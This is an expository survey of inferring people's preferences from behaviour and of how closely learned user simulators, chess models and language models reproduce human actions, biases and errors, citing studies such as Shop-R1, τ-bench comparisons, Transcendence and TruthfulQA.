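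Even a complete record of what people saw, knew and did would not establish what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by two things. A reward, R, gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. A planner, p, is the way the person turns wants into actions, including all their biases and lapses. Together they produce the person's policy, π:

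p(R) = π.

The observer is assumed to know π perfectly and has to work out p and R.

The theorem states that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the given policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by other researchers on the possible harm. Whatever a program does without knowing the reward, its loss under some reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

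Suppose that someone reopens a social media feed at 2 a.m. every night. All of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for opening the feed | Reward for sleeping | How the person chooses | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, enjoys the feed | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Find more posts |
| Anti-rational, hates the feed | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Block the feed |
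| No goal | 0 | 0 | Opens the feed whatever the reward | Nothing, since no outcome is better |
| Wants sleep, gives in to temptation | 0 | 1 | Takes the action that is most tempting at the time | Help the person to stop |

The log doesn't support one explanation over another, though most people would choose the last, or perhaps the first. Recording more behaviour doesn't help to choose between them. If the person installs an app on Sunday to block the feed and deletes it on Tuesday, a rational person who wanted to do exactly that would have behaved in the same way. Some of the methods described earlier avoid the problem, but only by assuming a particular bias, such as giving in to temptation.

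A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out the planner and the reward. They then argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit the behaviour can compute the behaviour by applying one to the other. The program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
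2. A few extra instructions turn the behaviour into a person with no goal. A few others turn it into a rational person whose reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else, or into an anti-rational person with the opposite reward. These three explanations are therefore among the simplest possible.
3. Reversing both the true reward and the true planner takes only a few more instructions. The explanation in which the person wants the exact opposite is therefore about as simple as the true one.

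They also suspect that the true explanation is much more complicated than the three artificial ones, because it has to specify the strength of every human bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is a conjecture, but the third step does not depend on it. Even if the conjecture were wrong, simplicity would still not distinguish a person's aims from their opposite.

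The strongest technical objection is that what counts as "a few" instructions depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result holds for any reasonable language, though nobody has settled what "reasonable" means.

Beliefs are just as hard to infer. The person with the feed may expect an urgent message at 2 a.m. and have no interest in the posts. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that an observer can describe any system, even a thermostat, as if it were pursuing some goal given some beliefs, although the description may be trivial. Usually, many such descriptions fit the same behaviour. McGregor and colleagues consider this a strength of their approach, because they treat goals and beliefs as ways of describing a system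 rather than hidden facts about it. But the choice of description matters when an assistant has to decide whether to block the feed.

None of this affects a simulated user, because every explanation in the table predicts the same behaviour.

### Learning a person's biases from tasks with known aims

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the theorem and ask how little a program has to assume. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that wrongly attributes the missed deadline to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the paper so the student can write it again.

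Their program instead learns the student's way of planning from data. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, because a person who always seeks the worst outcome could also plan consistently. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to rational or that the program is given the person's aims in some of the tasks.

When the person's aims are known in some tasks, a neural network first learns from those tasks how the person turns wants into actions. The program then keeps this network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in the other tasks. For the owner of the feed, a suitable task with a known aim might be a paid puzzle with a midnight deadline. If the person keeps stopping to look at the feed and loses the money, the program learns how they fail when their aim is clear. It can use this to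 infer what they want at 2 a.m., as long as they fail in the same way then.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who moved around a small grid with good and bad squares. Some gave in to temptation, some misjudged risks and others planned only a few steps ahead. Learning the bias gave better results than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from approximating planning with a neural network instead of calculating it exactly. A better network could reduce that loss, but the program would still need the assumptions.

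### Watching people when circumstances change

Economists have a long history of inferring what people want from their choices, and Rawat and Rust survey the conditions under which this has a unique answer. In the standard model, people choose better actions more often, and the ratio of two probabilities gives the difference in value:

log( π(a | x) / π(b | x) ) = Q(x, a) − Q(x, b),

where Q is the total value of an action, including its later consequences, measured in units that depend on how random the choices are.

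Suppose on work nights the person opens the feed 80% of the time and goes to sleep the other 20%. The feed is then worth log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than sleep. This could mean the feed gives 1.39 units of pleasure and has no downside the next day. It could also mean the feed gives 3.39 units of pleasure and the next day's tiredness takes away 2. The two explanations differ on Fridays, when the person can sleep late and avoid being tired. The first predicts that they will open the feed 80% of the time, and the second predicts 97%.

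Rawat and Rust cite a proof that generalises this example. Researchers can identify someone's rewards, up to a constant that doesn't affect the choice, by observing that person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Another solution is to fix the value of one action in every situation. For example, a study of serial fiction assumed that a reader who stops reading gets zero value from then on, and used this to estimate how much readers valued each chapter.

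A known aim can also help to identify beliefs. Professional tennis players want to win, so researchers have used their serves to infer what they believe about their chances with each type. Researchers can also infer aims when the beliefs are known. In *Inverse Active Sensing*, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020) take the accuracy of medical tests as known and infer from a doctor's choice of tests how the doctor weighs missed diagnoses, delays and costs.

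These approaches add either a change of circumstances or a fact about the person that the log does not contain. They can work very well when their assumptions are close to the truth. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16–24%.

But all of them assume that people choose rationally, apart from some randomness, so they do not refute Armstrong and Mindermann. An anti-rational person with the opposite reward would behave just as the rational person does, both on work nights and on Fridays. More realistically, the person may care about tomorrow's tiredness but forget it at 2 a.m., and the calculation would then underestimate how much the tiredness matters to them.

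### Asking people

Asking people what they want gives a direct statement that clicks cannot supply. But an answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational person would give the wrong one. Relying on answers therefore means assuming that people usually know what they want and try to say so. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it concerns what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot come from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must already share many such assumptions.

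People's answers about what they value and what is rational are not always stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their own values, that people sometimes change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument, and that they have trouble seeing their own biases. Someone scrolling a feed at 2 a.m. may ask for five more minutes and regret it at breakfast. The designer of an assistant has to decide which answer the assistant should follow. The assistant could, for example, ask in the afternoon whether the person wants the feed blocked at midnight, and let them reverse the decision only on the following day.

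## How closely learned user models match real people

Researchers can test how well a model predicts people's actions by comparing its predictions with actions left out of its training data. This does not require knowing what those people want. In recent tests, trained models correctly predicted between a sixth and two fifths of online shoppers' actions and more than half of chess players' moves. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a match and which actions the test includes.

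### Three measures and the noise ceiling

Exact match is the share of recorded actions that a model predicts in every detail. If a shopper typed a search, the model must produce the same words. Before each prediction, the model is given everything the real shopper did up to that point, so its own earlier mistakes cannot build up as they would if it simulated a whole session.

A simulator can also match people as a group without predicting any individual. One measure of this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P gives the shares of real users who do each thing, Q gives the shares of simulated users, and M is the average of the two, then

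JS = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

where KL is the KL divergence described earlier. The result is 0 when the shares are identical. On the page with three products, a model that always picks A predicts more individual clicks than one that samples from the fitted probabilities. But its JS is 0.16, while the sampling model's is 0.

Developers mostly use simulators to test or train other systems, so researchers also measure the effect on those systems. They check whether a chatbot succeeds as often with simulated users as with people, or whether people prefer a chatbot trained with the simulator.

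People are partly unpredictable, so no model can be expected to reach an exact-match score of 100%. On the page with three products, even a model with every probability correct is right only 60% of the time. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. A score of 17% is good if the ceiling is 20% but poor if it is 90%. Estimating the ceiling requires many people in exactly the same situation, and two shoppers rarely reach the same page after the same history. The shopping and chess studies did not measure it. In conversation studies, researchers have instead measured how closely one group of real people matches another.

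A model's maximum possible accuracy is higher when it has more data about each person. If 60 of 100 people clicked on A, and those 60 always choose A, a model that can distinguish them from the others can exceed the 60% accuracy it would get by predicting A for everyone.

### Predicting a shopper's next action

Lu and colleagues measured exact match on held-out sessions from their log of Amazon shopping. They calculated accuracy for each session and then averaged the results, so that long sessions would not dominate. DeepSeek-R1, the best model given only instructions, matched 11.86% of actions. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, matched 4.25% with instructions alone and 17.26% after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). The examples included machine-written reasons for the shoppers' actions. When fine-tuned without those reasons, the model matched 16.67%.

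A program that always predicted that the shopper would leave might do about as well as these models. Shoppers left without buying in 86% of the sessions, and each session has about six actions to predict, so the program would score roughly 14% if the test sessions resemble the rest of the log. The prompted models scored lower partly because they kept shopping, or bought something, when real shoppers closed the window.

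Exact match is also a harsh test, because a model gets no credit for a search that means the same thing in other words. Lu and colleagues point out that even the same person might not repeat a typo or a stray click. Their models also read a text version of each page, without the product photographs that shoppers see. Lu and colleagues conclude that such simulators may already be useful for finding usability problems, but are not reliable enough for comparing two versions of a page, where a small difference in behaviour can decide the result.

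The OPeRA dataset, which Wang and colleagues collected with a browser plugin, can be used to test predictions about individuals. Participants filled in a survey about their background, personality and shopping habits, and some also gave an interview. A model can receive this information as a "persona", a description of the shopper. GPT-4.1, the best of four prompted models, matched about 22% of 902 actions by 15 people, with or without the persona. Most mistakes were clicks on the wrong thing, which made up 61% to 76% of each model's predictions.

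When Lu and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on OPeRA, the same seven-billion-parameter model matched 35.14% of actions, twice its score on the Amazon log. The difference between the two scores is larger than the gain from fine-tuning on the Amazon log.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

Two later projects continued training with reinforcement learning. The model makes several predictions of the next action and receives a reward for those that match what the shopper did. This is still imitation, because the reward depends on matching the shopper, not on whether the purchase was good. *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) gave partial credit for the right kind of action and much more for the right button or search words. *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu et al., 2025) gave full credit only for an exact match and added personas.

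| Test | Actions | Departures | Exact match after fine-tuning | Exact match after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop-R1 on an Amazon log | 1,879 | 27% | 16.76% | 27.72% |
| Shop-R1 on OPeRA | 1,508 | none | 20.23% | 38.44% |
| Customer-R1 on OPeRA | 902 | 4% | 35.14% | 39.58% |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the models differ in size and even the two OPeRA tests contain different actions. The Shop-R1 test includes scrolling, which accounts for 36% of its actions, while the Customer-R1 test includes departures instead of scrolling.

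Shop-R1's gain on the Amazon log is also unimpressive, because most of it came from predicting departures. Reinforcement learning added about 206 correct predictions, of which about 164 were departures. The trained model scored 27.72% overall, while always predicting departure would score 27.2%. It correctly predicted 82% of departures but only about 7.5% of clicks and about 7.5% of searches. A version with half a billion parameters reached the same overall score by correctly predicting 97% of departures and little else.

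Zhang and colleagues designed the larger rewards for clicks and searches to prevent this shortcut. When they removed those rewards, the model rarely predicted anything except departure, yet its exact match stayed at about 28%, so the overall percentage doesn't reflect this large difference in behaviour. The rewards did help with the harder actions, raising correct predictions from 3.8% to 7.5% for searches and from 4.9% to 7.4% for clicks.

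In OPeRA, 87% of the test actions are clicks, so a model can take a shortcut by mostly predicting clicks. When Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first, the model matched 24.72% of actions but never predicted that a shopper would leave. It predicted typing only four times, although the shoppers typed 76 times. Fine-tuning first gave the model some experience of rare actions, and reinforcement learning then improved the fine-tuned model.

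Wang and colleagues also tested whether the persona mattered to Customer-R1. Its predictions matched exactly 39.58% of the time with the right persona, 37.80% with none and 28.94% with personas shuffled between shoppers. The drop after shuffling shows that the model uses the description, but the right persona gave only 16 more matches out of 902 than no persona, which could be chance. The persona helped more in predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. The model scored 79 with the persona and 60 without, on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed and false predictions.

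### Replacing simulated customers with people

τ-bench is a test of customer-service agents, AI systems that can look up and change a customer's bookings or orders. Normally, a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in its 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. All of them dealt with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

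Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 by averaging six comparisons with people. Four concern the customer's behaviour: style, how much information they give at once, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. The other two concern how often the agent succeeds and how the customer rates it. If people do something at a rate H and the simulator does it at a rate M, the score for that behaviour is

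100 × 2 × (the smaller of H and M) / (H + M).

For example, these are four of the rates for GPT-4o, with the scores they imply:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite words, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Signs of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

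Different groups of people matched each other with an overall score of 92.7, which is the practical ceiling for a simulator. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM-8B, which Naous and colleagues trained to write as users do, scored 62.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. These simulators made the task easier by giving all the details at the start and staying cooperative when the agent made a mistake.

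The agent succeeded less often with the four simulators built to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions. GPT-4o's success rate also dropped when Naous and colleagues replaced a chatbot with their purpose-built simulator. Zhou and colleagues' explanation makes that drop harder to interpret, because the simulator could have made the task harder by being more realistic or by following its role-play instructions badly.

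A simulator can also give useful test results without sounding human. GPT-4o's style score was only 31.5. But when Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people.

Telling a simulator to act more like a person did not make it match people better overall. In a trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share of messages showing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional language did not increase. The overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

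The human comparison also has two weaknesses that could make the real gap larger than the measured one. Participants were acting out someone else's problem, and real customers who want their own money back may be less patient. The team also used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which participants played their part poorly. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, so the screening may have removed some realistic awkwardness. The success rates depend on an automatic check of the final bookings and orders, and participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check.

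### Comparing whole populations of users

An average can match even if the simulator represents only one type of user. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, therefore compared how 24 simulators and real people spread across many types of behaviour. They used 5,000 real coding conversations and 5,000 real writing conversations from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. Their method works like this:

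1. A language model summarises what the user wanted in each real conversation. The simulator then pursues the same goal in a new conversation with a chatbot.
2. A language model describes the user's behaviour in every conversation, real or simulated, including how they make requests, give background and respond to answers.
3. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers and sorts the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
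4. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the share of real users in each group with the share of simulated ones.

To find out how small the divergence could be, the team matched each real conversation with one from a different person who had a similar goal. The divergence between these two sets of real users was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulator for coding was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.246. The best for writing was UserLM-8B, at 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. The best writing simulator without that overlap was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.466.

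Simulators also resembled one another more than they resembled people, so using several does not easily replace a varied group of users. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation lowered the divergence only to 0.226.

Some of the gap may come from the chatbot rather than the simulator. The real users talked to ChatGPT, while the simulators talked to a newer model, Qwen3.5. People who get better answers complain less and ask different follow-up questions. The difference in chatbots doesn't affect the comparison between two sets of real users, because both talked to ChatGPT.

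Rankings also changed with the task. HumanLM-opinion, another purpose-built simulator, scored 0.247 on coding, almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 46.9 out of 100 in the customer-service study. A coding simulator needs only a general goal, whereas a simulated airline customer must follow detailed instructions about names, dates and bookings. A good result on one kind of conversation is therefore weak evidence of how a simulator will do on another.

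### Training an assistant on simulated users

An imperfect simulator can still be useful if training with it makes an assistant better at helping people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes an experiment in which several copies of one small assistant trained with different simulators. Language models scored each conversation, and the scores served as rewards for reinforcement learning. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on people's messages in WildChat.

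In one study, 283 people each compared two assistants side by side on a writing task for at least five turns. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time.

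The researchers then varied the simulators' size and tested the assistants on a set of real user requests, with language models as judges. Larger role-playing simulators did not produce significantly better assistants. With fine-tuned simulators, the assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant was 68% when the simulator had 7 or 14 billion parameters and 75% when it had 32 billion. A larger model can learn more from records of real users, but without such records it may use its extra ability to write clearer messages than people do.

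In the automatic test, the advantage of training with the fine-tuned simulator was largest for creative writing, role-playing and editing. It was not significant for mathematics or coding, where a good answer depends less on understanding the user over several turns.

These results favour fine-tuning on human data, while the customer-service results favour general-purpose models. The two studies used their simulators for different purposes. An assistant in training benefits from a wide variety of human messages, even if the simulator sometimes loses track of its goal, but a customer-service test doesn't work if the simulated customer forgets which flight to change.

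### Predicting chess moves

Maia-3, a chess model that Monroe and colleagues introduced in 2026, predicted the exact move a human played in 57.1% of 884,049 positions from blitz (fast) games on Lichess. The previous best model, Allie, matched 55.9% of moves, and Maia-2 matched 52.0%. Maia-3 takes both players' ratings into account. Its lead over earlier models held across a wide range of skill levels and was larger for stronger players.

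Chess is easier to predict than shopping for several reasons. A player typically has at least 20 legal moves, while a web page can contain thousands of things to click and a search box accepts any text. A chess log records the whole position, but the shopping models' input leaves out the photographs and anything the shopper read elsewhere. Chess players nearly always want to win, and a rating summarises their skill. A shopper may want to buy something, compare prices or pass the time.

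Maia-3 predicts human chess moves better when it sees the previous seven positions as well as the current one, although most of that history doesn't affect which move is best. Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier moves reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. Showing the model 31 previous positions did not improve its predictions significantly further.

Nobody knows how close 57.1% is to the highest achievable accuracy. Enlarging the model from 23 million to 79 million parameters added only half a percentage point. This could mean that little predictable behaviour remains to be learned, or that the model needs a different design or more information about the player. Opening positions that thousands of players reach would allow a direct estimate of how often players choose the same move, but the test excludes the first ten moves because a model can easily memorise them.

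The test also excludes moves made after a player first has less than 30 seconds left, and Monroe and colleagues removed such moves from the training data too. These moves are harder to predict because players are in a hurry. The 57.1% therefore does not cover mistakes people make when running out of time.

### Which human errors the models get right

None of these scores measures human errors separately. A shopping model can improve its exact match by predicting when shoppers leave, and a chess model can improve it by predicting good moves that most players find. Lu and colleagues call for tests that directly check whether simulators reproduce human patterns of error. Until such tests exist, the best evidence comes from examples and from comparing how often people and models do particular things.

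Fine-tuned shopping models reproduce some of the trial and error in real searches. After one shopper typed "tee conector", the fine-tuned Qwen model correctly predicted that the shopper would search next for "tee connector", while Claude predicted a click on a product already on the page. People searched 2.82 times per session on average, often because the first attempt was badly worded. The fine-tuned model came closer to this pattern and was also better at predicting when shoppers would give up. These examples show a model following a person's mistake with a plausible correction, but they don't show that it would make the original typo at the right moment.

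Prompted models tend to omit hesitation, incomplete information and giving up. On OPeRA, Claude and Llama predicted none of the 40 departures. In the customer-service study, a real customer gave only a name and postcode when asked for them, and later admitted not knowing which order was the right one. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences and needed three turns instead of eight. In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or point out an error, but not users who write short, blunt commands.

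The models also produce behaviour that is rare or absent in people. Prompted shopping models bought too much and used filters too often, perhaps because developers train them to complete tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro added enthusiastic thanks, greetings and farewells. GPT-4o sometimes exaggerated a customer's uncertainty, and in one conversation it generated a line about possibly being cursed with bad luck.

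Fine-tuning a user model on human data does not stop it from making errors that people don't. UserLM-8B expressed certainty in 10.6% of its customer-service messages, compared with 1.0% for people, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. An agent trained with such a simulated customer learns to handle a mistake that real customers do not make.

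## Whether human errors cancel out, persist or grow

A model that copies a group of people perfectly makes their mistakes as often as they do. Developers often sharpen such a model towards its most probable actions. Sharpening can make the model better at the task than anyone who contributed to the log, but it can also turn a slight bias into a near certainty. The result depends on whether people's mistakes are spread over many actions or concentrated on one.

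### One calculation, opposite results

Suppose two groups of chess players each face a position with one good move. In the first group, 40% find it and the other 60% split evenly among six bad moves. In the second group, 45% find it and the other 55% all make the same bad move. A developer trains one model on each group, then sharpens both models' predictions by lowering the temperature, τ.

At a temperature of 0.1, the power 1/τ in the temperature formula is 10. The first model's chance of playing the good move becomes

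0.4¹⁰ / (0.4¹⁰ + 6 × 0.1¹⁰) = 99.9994%,

and the second model's chance of playing the bad move becomes

0.55¹⁰ / (0.55¹⁰ + 0.45¹⁰) = 88%.

| Temperature | Good move, if mistakes scatter | Good move, if players share one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the fitted policy) | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 72.7% | 40.1% |
| 0.25 | 97.7% | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.999% | 11.9% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The second group of players is more accurate than the first but produces by far the worse model. If one action is r times as probable as another, sharpening with temperature τ makes it r^(1/τ) times as probable. In the first group, the good move is four times as common as any single bad move, so at τ = 0.1 it becomes 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as probable. This works even if players choose the good move less than half the time, as long as it is more common than each alternative. In the second group, the good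 move is slightly less common than a bad one, and no temperature below 1 can reverse that order.

A real log contains both kinds of situation, so whether sharpening helps overall depends on how common each kind is and how much it matters to the task.

### Chess models that outplay the people they learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues study when a model can outscore every person in its training data. They first prove that a model sampled at a temperature of 1 cannot. When each person contributes equally to the data, the fitted policy is the average of their policies, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which is never higher than the best one. For example, a model trained on three players who choose good moves 50%, 60% and 70% of the time will choose good moves 60% of the time.

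They also prove that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if always taking the most probable action does. This condition holds for a single person who knows the best action but sometimes picks at random. It also holds for a group of specialists who are each right in their own area and guess elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two areas. The proofs use a slightly different temperature formula from the one above, but both select the most probable action as the temperature approaches zero.

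To test the theory, the team trained three networks on games from Lichess, one using only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The training data gave each game as text and did not include the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its difficulty levels.

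At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500, well above those of any player they had learned from. The third did not surpass the players it had learned from.

The improvement came mainly from a few positions. In 100 games played by the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The network also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonably and blunder at different moments, so a blunder is rarely the most common choice in a position.

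Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of variety in its data. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those rated up to 1300, and least among those rated up to 1500. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player may not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way, because most players rated 1500 are held back by the same gap in understanding. This explanation is plausible but rests on only three networks. Another possible explanation is that a fairly small network that is not given the board position struggles to play much better than 1500.

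Zhang and colleagues add that although their model removed errors, this is not evidence that it can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outdo the people in a log: skill denoising (removing scattered errors), skill selection and skill generalisation. They tested all three by training a language model on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places.

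In the denoising test, each expert had 20% of the facts right, and their errors were independent. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

Skill selection relies on people writing more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of medical ones, while a doctor does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If they contribute equally to both subjects, a model that samples from the fitted policy also scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, the model scores 84% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%) without any sharpening. This does not contradict the proof about plain sampling, which assumed that everyone is equally likely to supply any example.

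Abreu and colleagues give the condition for two people, a and b. A model can beat them both only if

average of (a's score − b's score) × (a's share of the text − b's share) > 0,

where the average runs over the test questions. In their experiment, each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who mostly wrote about their own areas, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

Skill selection could also protect a model from a misconception that most people share, if the people who hold it rarely write about the subject. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it created wrong facts by random substitution instead of giving many experts the same wrong belief. Many ordinary logs also don't meet the condition, because beginners play more chess games than grandmasters, and a shop records clicks from all its visitors, including those who know little about the products.

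In skill generalisation, nobody in the log knows the answer, but different people know parts of it. For example, one expert may know who someone's mother is, and another may know where the mother was born. A model with a billion parameters correctly answered 34% of questions that required combining two such facts, compared with 20% for shortcuts based on which words often occur together. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it could write down the intermediate fact first. The model needed training examples that combined two facts, and it did better with more of them.

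### Why a larger vote does not remove a shared mistake

Taking the most probable action amounts to a vote among the people in the log, and a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) shows what a vote between right and wrong cannot fix. Let S be everything the voters have in common, such as their training or the page in front of them, and let p(S) be the chance that any one of them is right given S. As the number of voters grows,

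chance that the majority is wrong → chance that p(S) < ½.

If a misleading layout sends most shoppers to the wrong product on a fifth of a shop's pages, the majority choice will be wrong on about a fifth of the pages, whether the log holds a thousand visits to each page or a million. If shared influences never push people's accuracy below one half, the majority will still be right given enough votes, but more votes are needed than if people chose independently. When the correlation between voters is 0.1, the vote share among a thousand people varies about as much as it would among ten independent people.

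Voting among language models also fails to cancel errors that the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), when one model is asked the same question repeatedly, its answers can agree strongly because it repeats its own error, so the agreement looks like confidence.

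Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share more errors than people do. But *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cautions that the average of many human forecasts is often only modestly better than a single forecast picked at random, and that famous successes may have given a misleading impression of how much averaging helps.

### Biases and falsehoods in language models

People often repeat false claims, and a model that learns from their writing may repeat them too. Researchers call these claims imitative falsehoods. A model that fits the text more closely also fits its mistakes more closely, so better imitation does not solve the problem. The standard test is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions that Lin and colleagues published in 2022. It became well known because larger models alone did not solve the problem.

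Models now do much better on that test. In 2025, Lin and colleagues released a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, and current models come close to the human score on it. But the score is hard to interpret. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues built a simple classifier that never saw the questions and used only six features of an answer, such as its length and its number of negative words. It told correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correct answer to a question about a misconception often denies something, so "no" and "not" are useful clues.

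Namjoo and colleagues also cite a small language model that scored 83% after training on the answers alone. They released a reduced set of 476 questions on which the six features barely help. Until developers routinely report scores on tests like this, it will be unclear how much of the improvement comes from better knowledge and how much from clues in the wording.

Models also show some of the biases that psychologists have found in people. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to find out which stage of training produces them. They measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to pairs of prompts. To test anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just mentioned, one prompt asks the model to choose an allocation level, and the other first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers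 gives a score from −1 to 1, and a positive score indicates the bias usually found in people.

Itzhak and colleagues studied two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different collections of instructions and answers. They fine-tuned each model on both collections, three times each with different random settings. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar bias scores than models that shared a fine-tuning collection, which suggests that pretraining influenced the biases more than fine-tuning did. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how clearly groups separate, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random grouping. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

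This is good evidence that fine-tuning data is not the main source of the differences, but weaker evidence that models copy their biases from people. Even 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlap a lot. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size as well as in the text they learned from. One test measured whether a believable conclusion makes an argument seem more valid. The developers' fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50, in the human direction, while fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32, in the opposite direction. Both had scored close to zero before fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates hidden tendencies that fine-tuning brings out. Researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models on different text to show that human writing causes these tendencies, which the team considered too expensive.

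The same text can also teach a model both a common mistake and its correction. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested the open model OLMo 3 at many points during pretraining. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs $0.10, but it costs $0.05. The 32-billion-parameter version repeatedly switched between favouring the intuitive answer and the correct one, while the 7-billion-parameter version mostly stayed with the intuitive answer. The larger version also switched between judging claims by how plausible they sounded and by whether they were true.

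These swings continued after trillions of tokens of training, although the model's scores on ordinary tests were stable. Wen and colleagues think that simple and more general ways of answering compete for limited space in the network, and that the latest training data determines which one the model uses. The results show that a human error's frequency in the training text is not enough to predict whether a model will make it, but they come from models before fine-tuning, and a finished chatbot might answer differently.

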